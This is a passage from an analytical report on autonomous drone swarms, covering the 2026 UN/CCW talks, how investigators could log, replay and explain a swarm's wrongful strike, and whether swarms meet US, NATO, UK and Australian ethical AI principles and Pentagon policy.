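According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". It prefers to rely on existing law and on the principle that people cannot hand responsibility for compliance to machines. In September it praised the chair's efforts at balance but wanted the text to state existing law accurately and separate it from anything new. Part of this request is reasonable for a state outside the Protocol, but the request also makes it harder to turn a useful practice, such as keeping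 logs, into an obligation.

Russia called the revised draft a step towards compromise while asking for more changes, but by November it was less conciliatory. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying the Guardian's coverage, describes Russia as drawing out the talks to resist stricter limits. It also places Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, although Ukraine's army has an interest in autonomous drones.

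Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also said that the report should not oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Investigators might need this material if a swarm attacked the wrong target.

### The votes and the new mandate

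In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. In a statement quoted by Anews, the ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. This count and the 76 states that Human Rights Watch had counted a month earlier measure different things, because a state can vote for a resolution in New York without committing itself to negotiate a binding protocol in Geneva. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

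The CCW's five-yearly review conference met from 16 to 20 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

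They did not get that mandate. After talks into the early morning of 21 November, the conference asked the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said participants settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and renewed its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

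A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would need to define the term, and the definition would determine which swarms were banned. If the term referred to a weapon's effects, as it did in the ICRC's August paper, an army could keep a swarm whose drones took unforeseeable routes to targets that people had approved. If it referred to the behaviour of every component, the ban could cover most swarms that coordinate by auction or emergent rules, including some that pose little danger to civilians.

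The new mandate places no limits on swarms. Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028 and states adopt it, the protocol will bind only states that consent to it, because CCW members can choose which protocols to join.

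## Can a swarm's actions be explained and traced afterwards?

Investigators with good logs can often establish what each drone in a swarm did and which messages it received, but logs only partly explain why the software classified a tractor as a gun. The final text of the Geneva talks does not require weapons to be explainable or traceable, so for now each military decides how explainable and traceable to make its own.

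### Who needs an explanation, and of what?

Suppose the forty drones destroy all six guns, but drone 17 also hits the tractor and kills the farmer. The manufacturer reports that the group covered the box as designed.

If tests supported it, a statement like this would help a commander decide whether to launch. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of war, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue that she needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation she faces. They do not expect her to audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. Engineers should look for weaknesses during development and tell users what they find. The designers of the Patriot system that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 had paid too little attention to finding weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them.

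During the attack, the operator needs a reason she can check at a glance, such as an image with the supposed gun barrel outlined and a warning that the drone has seen it only from the front. She can't use a longer explanation if she has twenty seconds for each proposed strike.

An investigator can learn almost nothing about the farmer's death from the manufacturer's statement. The statement may be true of the group, but the investigator needs to know what drone 17 detected, why its software classified the object as a gun, whether other drones contributed, and who knew this could happen.

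The public, including the farmer's family, will want to know whether the army made a mistake, who is answerable for it and what will change. They don't need the technical details, but they have reason to distrust an account that only the army can check.

### Understanding a swarm and predicting it

People can understand a system without being able to predict it, as Reynolds found with his simulated flock. They can also predict how often a system will make errors without knowing what causes them. If a recognition program labels 100 out of 10,000 test images of tractors at dusk as guns, engineers can expect an error rate of about 1% in similar conditions.

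Kwik and Van Engers therefore treat foreseeability and explainability as separate problems. The commander mostly needs foreseeability, because she has to anticipate the effects of an attack before it starts, while the investigator mostly needs explainability.

An explanation can still improve predictions. If engineers found that the program was reacting to the tractor's upright exhaust pipe, they could warn commanders about other vehicles with upright pipes, even ones they had never tested. Without that explanation, they would know only the program's error rate in the conditions they had tested.

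### Why a swarm is harder to explain than one drone

Kwik and Van Engers point out that a system can be opaque even if people can interpret each model in it. A swarm can have this problem even if each drone follows simple rules.

Suppose a ridge blocks drone 9's radio, so drone 22 takes over its part of the search and circles to avoid a hill. Drone 17 turns towards the circling drone, sees a tractor from the front and classifies it as a gun. No message was an order to attack a tractor, and an investigator has to reconstruct the sequence from several drones' records. If forty drones each broadcast one message a second for thirty minutes, they send 72,000 messages, and the few that mattered may look like all the others.

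Many of the records may be gone. Some weapons destroy themselves when they hit a target, which makes later evaluation particularly difficult. In a swarm of such weapons, the surviving logs would come mainly from drones that did not attack. The enemy may also have shot down the drones whose messages influenced drone 17.

If engineers trained the drones, an investigator may find no readable rule, such as an instruction to turn towards a circling neighbour. The investigator also can't examine the targeting software in isolation, because a drone's movements affect what its sensors detect, and the same perception software may guide both its flight and its choice of targets.

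An enemy can unintentionally add to the confusion. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a fighter who disguises himself from the software and so contributes to its misclassifying a civilian.

### Research on explainable swarms

To find out what people would want a swarm to explain, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) gave 26 swarm experts a questionnaire about a civil rescue mission with two failures (*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*). From the answers, they identified six kinds of explanation and three obstacles: producing explanations can reduce a swarm's performance, explaining gets harder as the swarm grows, and the available information may be outdated or incomplete.

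The study collected expert opinions and did not test whether explanations helped operators. But the obstacles are likely to be worse in combat. Explanations need data from many drones, and sending it uses radio capacity that the drones need for coordination and that an enemy may be jamming.

More recent work has tested explanations on people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) studied simulated robots that had learned tasks such as rescuing victims and fighting fires. Each robot saw only nearby squares of a grid, and the robots had no common clock. The researchers' software joins the lists of tasks each robot completed wherever robots worked on the same task, producing a diagram of which tasks must have come before others. The diagram leaves the order of two tasks open if it cannot be determined from the records.

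The software also answers questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it under particular conditions, and what they do next. It uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for uncertain ones. For example, it might answer that task A must be complete, and task B may need to be complete, before two robots do task C.

Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with information from the diagrams, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate chart for each robot. In a second study, 21 participants did better on all three types of question with the new answers. The participants were mostly young adults recruited through university mailing lists, but the results are good evidence that people understand a group better when software combines its members' records.

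The software's answers were less certain in some settings. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and nineteen tasks, all 153 conditions in its answers to "when" questions were uncertain, because the robots' actions were so loosely synchronised. In a rescue task with nine robots, a hundred runs produced a hundred different diagrams. An investigator would therefore need a diagram of the actual mission, because a diagram of a typical run might leave out whatever led to the strike.

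These diagrams show what the robots do and in what order, but not what in a robot's training produced the behaviour. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) examines the learned program more closely, using a method called SHAP to estimate how strongly each thing an agent observes pushes it towards a particular movement. The researchers also retrain the agents without one kind of observation to see whether the group's behaviour collapses. They then test how an agent would move from other positions, to connect individual decisions with the group's pattern.

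With this approach, an engineer might discover that the forty drones gather because each reacts strongly to its neighbours' headings. It would be most useful before deployment, when the engineer can still change the design. It is less useful for explaining a particular strike, because retraining produces a different program from the one drone 17 was running.

Research on explaining learned behaviour is still far from combat conditions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to act otherwise. From one, the investigator might learn that drone 17 would have held fire if it had approached the tractor from the side.

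### What logs can recover

The investigator can recover a great deal if the designers decided before the mission what each drone should record.

| What the investigator wants to know | Records that would help | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Where drone 17 was when it fired | Position and time | Its true position, if it received false satellite signals |
| What it detected | The camera image and the software's confidence score | Why the network gave that score |
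| How other drones influenced it | The messages it received | Why the others sent them, if their logs are lost |
| Which instructions it followed | The software version, mission limits and stored random numbers | Whether anyone had considered such a situation |
| What the operator knew | A recording of her screen and commands | What she noticed and understood |

Longo, discussing drone swarms in crisis response, notes that software filters, combines and ranks information before an operator sees it. If drone 17 had detected a person beside the tractor but the display left this out, anyone reading only the drone's log would get the false impression that the operator had known.

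The drones' clocks also have to agree. A two-second error would misplace a drone flying at 20 metres per second by 40 metres, and could reverse the apparent order of two events. Messages help correct such errors, because a drone cannot receive a message before another sends it. If drones 17 and 22 exchanged no messages, directly or through others, their clocks may be the only evidence of which one turned first.

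Designers could have each drone send copies of its records to three others, so that the records survive if the drone is lost. If drone 17 destroys itself in its attack and the enemy shoots down 19 of the other 39 drones at random, the chance of losing all three copies is (19 × 18 × 17)/(39 × 38 × 37), or about 11%. The chance would be higher if drone 17 had sent the copies to its closest neighbours and the enemy shot them down together. Copying every camera image would also take up much of the radio network, so a drone might send only the image that led to an attack and keep the rest on board.

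Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the records. Tamper-evident logs, which Longo discusses, make later changes detectable. But he warns that logs and reviews can appear to show human control without supporting anyone's judgement. For example, a log could accurately record forty approvals in a minute, a pace that leaves little time to consider each one.

### Replay and counterfactual simulation

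A swarm's actions can be traced after a mission even if they were unpredictable beforehand, because a good log records what each drone's neighbours did. If a drone attacks a tractor, for example, engineers can feed the recorded images and messages into the same software, with the same stored random numbers, and check whether it again selects the tractor as a target. This works only if they have kept the exact software version and recorded every input that affected the decision.

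A replay shows what the software did with those inputs. To find out which inputs mattered, engineers can change them one at a time. If they edit the exhaust pipe out of the image and the software no longer classifies the tractor as a gun, the pipe contributed to the error. The test does not explain why the network learned to treat pipes as barrels, so they may also have to examine its training images.

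Finding out whether another drone contributed is harder, because removing it changes what the rest of the swarm does. Engineers would have to simulate the mission without drone 22, and one simulation would prove little because small differences can grow in a swarm. They could run a thousand simulations with drone 22 and a thousand without it, slightly varying the wind and starting positions. If drone 17 attacked the tractor in 900 of the simulations with drone 22 and 50 of those without it, drone 22 probably contributed.

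Even this method can miss a cause. Suppose drones 22 and 23 both circled over the tractor, and either alone would have attracted drone 17. Removing one of them would change nothing, so neither would seem to matter. The engineers would have to remove both together, but the 39 other drones form 741 pairs and 9,139 groups of three. They could narrow the search by starting with the drones whose messages reached drone 17 shortly before it turned.

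Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, use a language model to choose such experiments for simulated traffic. If a user asks why a car changed lanes, for example, the model can add or remove a vehicle in the simulation, or change how one behaves, for up to ten rounds before writing an explanation. In one case, the car stayed in its lane in simulations where a neighbouring vehicle did not merge into it, so the model's explanation was that the car had moved left to avoid the merging vehicle.

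All five language models tested produced explanations that scored at least 7.7% higher for correctness when they had access to the simulator. But another AI model gave the scores, and the ten scenarios involved at most five vehicles. The language models sometimes stopped querying the simulator too early or relied too heavily on the latest simulation. Gyevnár and colleagues don't know how the method would work with many more vehicles. An investigator could use such a program to suggest experiments, but would need to check the simulations behind its explanation, because a fluent account of a strike can still be wrong.

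Counterfactual simulation depends on how realistic the simulator is. If a simulator models low sun poorly, it may never reproduce the mistake that killed the farmer.

### Opaque weapons and the law

States have a legal duty to act against violations of the law of war and prevent them from happening again, which is difficult if nobody knows what went wrong. Kwik and Van Engers add that if several weapons use the same algorithm, the army has to correct all of them. If all the drones in a swarm run identical software, the army has to fix every one.

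An opaque weapon also makes it harder to prove intent. Kwik and Van Engers illustrate this with the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader whose algorithm manipulated a market by placing false orders. In 2017, an appeals court found sufficient evidence of intent, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for an algorithm that would do this. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, proving intent would have been much harder.

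The same could happen with a swarm. If an engineer had written a rule telling drones to attack whatever their neighbours gathered over, investigators could ask the engineer why. If the drones had learned this behaviour because it scored well in training, the engineer could truthfully say that nobody had asked for it. Opacity could then protect people who had avoided finding out what their weapon had learned.

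Causation raises a similar problem. If a gust of wind blows a commander's missile into a block of flats, the commander is still legally the cause of the damage, provided a reasonable person could have foreseen this. If nobody can establish why drone 17 attacked, it is hard to decide whether anyone should have foreseen the attack, and a court might hesitate to blame the user.

Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law of war, although no rule expressly bans such weapons. Their argument is stronger for the duties that follow an attack than for the attack itself, because thorough testing can let a commander foresee the effects of software she doesn't understand. They acknowledge that even after a wrongful strike, an army that can't find the cause can prevent another by withdrawing the weapon. Withdrawal would be expensive if every drone in the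 fleet used the same software, so an army also has a practical reason to want explanations.

A swarm that stores its images and messages and stays within limits a human has set is not fully opaque, even if its recognition software is a neural network. The argument therefore does not rule out such swarms. Kwik and Van Engers leave open how much performance an army should give up to make a weapon easier to interpret.

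### Explaining a weapon without helping the enemy

Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, wrote in June 2022 that modern algorithms make literal transparency "completely impractical" (quoted in Daniel Trusilo, *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Lieber Institute). His reason was that they combine enormous numbers of tiny calculations into conclusions that people could not reach quickly and might never recognise.

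Carter is right that nobody could follow every calculation in forty neural networks, but an investigator doesn't need to, just as an air crash investigator doesn't need to trace every signal in the flight computer. Someone investigating a swarm needs logs of the inputs and the action, and experiments that show which inputs made a difference. Carter's claim is a good argument against demanding literal transparency, but it doesn't justify failing to keep those logs.

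Armies have a different reason to resist openness. An enemy who understands a swarm can defeat it. If the enemy learned that the drones turn towards any neighbour that circles, they could lure the swarm to an empty field by circling a decoy drone above it. If they knew which shapes the software mistakes for guns, they could build cheap dummies or, much worse, draw the swarm towards civilians.

Armies can avoid most of this conflict between openness and secrecy by giving commanders the test results and investigators the full logs while keeping both secret from everyone else, as they already do with other classified information.

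Cryptographers have long followed a related rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a swarm uses random numbers to choose its routes, they can work like a key, because the army can change them for every mission. But fixing a weakness in the recognition software may take months of retraining and testing. Documents explaining that weakness are therefore dangerous if they leak, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have them. If an army doesn't produce such documents, its own commanders won't know about the weakness, and the enemy might still discover it by watching the swarm.

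An enemy may also capture drones and read their logs. Designers can reduce this risk by having each drone encrypt its records with a key that cannot decrypt them, and keeping the decryption key at headquarters. An enemy who captured a drone could still study its software and sensors, but could not read the records it had already encrypted.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when the people who need an explanation are outside the army. The farmer's family can't inspect secret logs, and the army has an interest in how the investigation turns out. An independent investigator with security clearance could examine the logs and publish a conclusion. Straight after the mission, the army could also publish a digital fingerprint of the logs, which is a short code calculated from their contents. The investigator could use the code to check that nobody had changed the logs since, and it would reveal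 nothing useful to the enemy. The family would still have to trust the investigator, but they would no longer have to rely on the army alone.

Even a short public explanation may help the enemy. If the army announced that its drones mistake tractors for guns in low sun, the enemy could park tractors as decoys at dusk. The army could stop using the swarm in those conditions and publish the cause after fixing the software. The family might then wait months for an answer, and an army that never fixed the fault could cite secrecy and never give one.

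## Do swarms comply with the ethical AI principles that militaries have adopted?

A military can build a swarm that complies with the main ethical AI principles, but the principles are worded so loosely that a military could also declare almost any swarm compliant. Militaries that adopt them commit to testing and understanding their AI systems, keeping humans responsible for them, and being able to stop a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles don't specify whether these requirements apply to a single drone or to the whole swarm.

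### The principles and their legal standing

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must use appropriate judgement and care, remain responsible for what they build and use, and take steps to reduce unintended bias. The relevant personnel need an appropriate understanding of the technology, and others must be able to audit its data sources and documentation. Each system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within them. A system also needs "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" (quoted by the Arms Control Association), and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

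In 2021, the thirty countries then in NATO adopted a similar set of principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

One of the five principles in the United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is "understanding", which Daniel Trusilo quotes in a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute. It requires engineers to build in ways to interpret a system throughout its life, but the Ministry of Defence considers absolute transparency "neither desirable nor practicable". The policy also lists unpredictable behaviour, especially in new or complex environments, among the risks of AI. The ministry followed the policy with JSP 936, its internal rules for dependable AI.

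Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* is stricter in holding that the basis of an AI decision should always be discoverable. Trusilo notes that people still debate what this means in practice. Taken literally, it would require the basis for drone 17's strike on the tractor to be discoverable even if the drone destroyed itself and its records. NATO asks only for applications that are "appropriately understandable", so a general account of how the software makes mistakes might be enough.

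*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) quotes two international texts from 2023 that are even broader. Under the US-led Political Declaration, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI. The Call to Action from the first REAIM summit, an intergovernmental meeting on military AI in The Hague, refers to ensuring human oversight.

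None of these texts is a treaty or a statute, so breaking one does not by itself violate the law of war. In the United States, the principles come from a memorandum by the defence secretary. A second memorandum reaffirmed them in 2021 and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice, on matters such as oversight, testing and training. Alissa Czyz, who led a congressional watchdog's review of the tenets, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they are "a memo, right, at the end of the day," and not a department instruction.

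Predictability is not one of the named principles in the American, NATO or British sets. Critics who object that nobody can predict what an individual drone will do therefore have to show that this leads to a violation of another principle, such as governability or understanding. It can, because an operator who cannot foresee how the drones will react to an order may be unable to stop them safely. But an unforeseen flight path over an empty field violates none of the principles.

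### When the Pentagon calls a swarm autonomous

The United States also has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) describes the current version, from January 2023, as the first major update since 2012. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. The directive (Department of Defense, 2023) requires designers to ensure that a weapon's users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It also requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon.

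According to a summary by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, weapons with AI must also be consistent with the 2020 principles. The directive is a more formal policy than a memorandum, so it gives the principles more weight for an armed swarm than a memorandum alone would. However, it binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

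The 2012 version of the directive set up a process in which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS. Those leaders could approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, so the directive did not require a person to approve or supervise every attack, although some readers assume it does.

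Whether a swarm complies depends largely on whether it counts as autonomous or only semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has selected. If an operator selects six guns for forty drones to attack, the swarm is probably semi-autonomous. If she orders the drones to attack any gun in a given area, the swarm is autonomous.

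An older weapon shows how broad the first category is. The CBU-105 bomb, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions called "skeets" over a group of armoured vehicles, and each skeet picks its own vehicle. Nobody knows beforehand which skeet will hit which vehicle, but the Pentagon considers the weapon semi-autonomous because a human has chosen the group. One bomb can cover about 1,500 by 500 feet. The operator's box in the artillery mission is about 360 times larger.

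The Pentagon was more cautious about the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition it began developing in the 1990s. It could search 62 square miles, more than six times the operator's box, for anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, the munition passed its tests, but officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. Long before it had AI principles, the Pentagon accepted not knowing which munition would hit which target, but it hesitated to let a munition find its own targets over a wide area.

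This is a sensible distinction, but it leaves out how the drones coordinate. A swarm that attacks six marked guns can count as semi-autonomous even if it runs on emergent rules that its engineers barely understand, so it can avoid the strictest review, which is for autonomous weapons. Someone would still have to ask whether the drones could mistake a tractor for one of the guns.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

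The 2020 principles were still part of the Pentagon's approach in October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The directive's definitions were still in use in July, when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But during the year the Pentagon changed what it means by "responsible AI" and made its requirements easier to set aside.

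The change began with a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Defense One (2026) reports that one section is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In GAO's summary, responsible AI now means using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications. In 2020 the term referred mainly to the Pentagon's own restraint and care.

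The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By that description, the board could waive swarm tests required by the directive or the principles. This does not show that it has done so, but a company that sells swarms to the Pentagon can no longer assume that such tests will stay mandatory if they would delay delivery.

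Other decisions that year point towards more control. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, directing agencies to make sure that the systems they field are steerable and controllable, with clear accountability (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make it easier to establish who is responsible for a swarm, though its leaders will also want to field swarms quickly.

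The new contract language led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

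Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California struck one down as invalid and as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this court applied a broader law, under which a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposes a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's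 products.

Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The Pentagon told the appeals court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This concern about reliability is fair, and there is a good argument that elected governments should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. But a supplier's terms were one of the few limits on target selection that the army did not set itself. Without them, a swarm's operators are bound by the law of war and by policies that the Pentagon writes, interprets and can waive.

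### Trusilo's argument

Trusilo's post for the Lieber Institute is the clearest attempt to apply these principles to swarms. He claims that complex AI systems will probably show emergent behaviour in real conflicts, so they may not do what people expect. In a swarm, this can make each drone less predictable but the group more reliable and robust, because an enemy finds the swarm harder to defend against.

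He concludes that predictability, transparency and reliability come in degrees, and that more of one may mean less of another, so militaries cannot simply call for all three. Assessors have to consider the level at which they judge a system, how much of each quality they need at that level, and how much risk they will tolerate. He wants them to define that tolerance even for unarmed systems, since human lives are at stake in any conflict.

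In his view, critics who find the drones too hard to explain and defenders who point to the swarm's reliability can both be right, because the critics are assessing the drones and the defenders are assessing the swarm as a whole.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a swarm only because its drones take unforeseen routes. But Trusilo uses "reliability" to mean success in achieving the swarm's objective, while the American and NATO principles also include safety in reliability. By his definition, a swarm that got past more air defences would be more reliable even if it also hit more tractors, though it could be less reliable under the American and NATO principles.

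The trade-off is also less strict than he suggests. To gain the advantage he describes, an army only needs to keep the enemy from predicting the drones' movements. A central planner could choose new routes for every mission and show them to the operator before launch, so that she would know what to expect but the enemy would not. An army therefore does not have to give up predictability to make its drones hard to shoot down, though emergent coordination may have other advantages, such as working without radio messages.

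### What happens if assessors can choose the level

Suppose the forty drones fly 100 test missions, and each drone strikes once per mission. They destroy all six guns in 98 missions. Of the 4,000 strikes, 40 hit a wrong object, and these 40 occur across 33 missions. The manufacturer could truthfully report that 98% of missions succeeded or that 99% of strikes were correct, and a critic could just as truthfully report that the swarm hit a wrong object in a third of its missions.

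Assessors can similarly choose whether to apply the explainability principle to the individual drones or to the whole swarm. If the drones follow three readable rules that together produce a pattern nobody understands, an assessor can explain the rules. The assessor can instead explain the group's behavior if each drone runs an opaque neural network but the group always spreads out over the box. A swarm would fail only if both the drones and the group's behavior were hard to explain.

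Critics could misuse the same freedom by insisting that every part of a weapon be predictable. They could then reject any swarm, but by that standard they would also have to reject artillery.

Trusilo asks assessors to consider the level. He does not recommend choosing whichever level gives the best result, but he gives no rule for choosing one. Without a rule, "both positions are valid" accurately describes the disagreement but does not help an official decide whether to buy the swarm.

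### What each principle is for

The official could start by asking why the army wants each quality. It wants reliability partly so that missions succeed, and their success depends on the group. It wants traceability so that investigators can find out why a particular strike happened, which they can't learn from the group's average performance.

Governability is meant to let people stop harm while it is happening, so it applies to each drone and to the swarm as a whole. If the operator could stop only the whole swarm, she might hesitate to abandon the mission because of one doubtful drone. If she could stop only one drone at a time, she would have to give forty separate orders to respond to a fault in software shared by forty drones.

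A principle can have more than one purpose. Reliability also protects civilians, and for them the number of wrong strikes matters more than the number of guns destroyed. The level still cannot be chosen freely, because the swarm has to pass at every level that any of the purposes requires. In the 100-mission example, the manufacturer would have to report the 98%, the 40 wrong strikes and the 33 missions together.

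Armies could still disagree about the purpose of a principle. An officer might say that traceability is only meant to help engineers improve the fleet, so a summary of common errors would be enough. The Australian wording counts against this reading because it refers to the basis of AI decisions. NATO's wording doesn't settle the question. An army can avoid the argument by writing down each principle's purpose before the tests, when nobody knows which level will look better.

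Mitigating bias requires data from more than one drone or mission. Suppose the software mistakes 4% of old tractors with upright exhaust pipes for guns, but only 0.2% of newer tractors. If one tractor in ten is old, the overall error rate is under 0.6%, which hides that owners of old tractors face twenty times the risk that owners of newer ones face. If most of the old tractors belong to one poor minority, the software puts that group in greater danger, although nobody intended it. The swarm can increase that danger if one drone's mistake brings others to the same farm.

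The table applies this reasoning to the forty-drone mission.

| Principle | What it asks of a single drone | What it asks of the swarm | Evidence that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named person answers for the choice of each target, or for letting the software choose | A named commander answers for the launch, the box, the time limit and the number of drones | Signed decisions, with a record of what each person knew and how long they had |
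| Explainability | Someone can give the reasons why drone 17 classified the tractor as a gun | Someone can give the reasons why the drones gathered over the farm | Users who have read the explanation correctly foresee errors in cases they have not seen |
| Traceability | Investigators can recover the image, messages and software version behind each strike | Investigators can put the drones' actions in order and see which drones influenced others | Outsiders reconstruct a staged wrong strike after testers have destroyed some of the drones |
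| Reliability | It recognises guns and its equipment works | It destroys the guns, stays in the box and hits nothing else | Results from many separate missions, with every wrong strike and the conditions listed |
| Governability | The operator can stop it without stopping the others | The operator can stop all the drones, and they stop by themselves if they lose contact | Abort trials under jamming, timed until the last drone stops |
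| Bias mitigation | It does not mistake one community's vehicles for guns more often than another's | The drones do not multiply such mistakes by following one another | Error rates for each kind of object, place and light, from many missions |

A swarm that attacks six marked guns in open country could plausibly pass every row of the table. Its drones can check their images against the guns' expected locations, and its designers can store logs and make permission to fire expire. A swarm that attacks any gun among farms and villages would struggle most with reliability and bias, because the army would need error rates for everything in the box that might look like a gun. A swarm must pass every row, so one with perfect logs would still fail if it could not be stopped.

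Some of the evidence would be expensive to gather, because engineers would have to destroy drones to test whether the logs survive and fly hundreds of missions in poor weather. Compliance may therefore be easier for a cheap, small swarm with a narrow task than for a large one with many uses. The American and NATO texts encourage narrow tasks by tying tests to well-defined uses. Tests of eight drones in a desert, for example, would only provide evidence about groups of about eight in deserts.

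### How armies assess systems in practice

Official reviews suggest that assessments are usually less thorough than this. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which automatically identify targets. Most had at least begun to follow the six tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, KJZZ reports. Six officials had identified risks in using their system in operations.

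Ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about later monitoring. GAO's findings about the office in charge are more worrying. In February the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI, and officials did not expect to fill the rest. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The council where officials discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

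Understaffing matters more for swarms than for simpler systems, because someone has to design tests for the group as well as for each drone. A project manager with no expert to ask is likely to test the camera, the radio and the bomb release, but not how the drones affect one another.

In 2020, Switzerland tried a more direct method when the Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre, part of the government's defence procurement office, assessed the ethical risks of four robotic systems. Trusilo considers the trial a success, and it is useful evidence that officials can examine real machines against ethical criteria instead of just endorsing a list. But the evaluations also raised the question of how to deal fully with emergent behaviour and its effects on transparency, reliability and predictability. Trusilo does not describe the four systems as a swarm, so the trial doesn't show whether the method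 would work for one.

Assessors could extend such a trial by testing a single drone first, then flying groups of eight, twenty and forty over the same ground with the same decoys. If the rate of wrong strikes per drone rose with group size, the drones would probably be passing errors to one another, which a test of a single drone could not reveal.

The United Kingdom has senior officers specifically responsible for the ethical use of AI. Their report, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers how to put policy into practice. Because the officers are named, investigators know whom to question about a swarm, but the officers work for the ministry that wants to use it.

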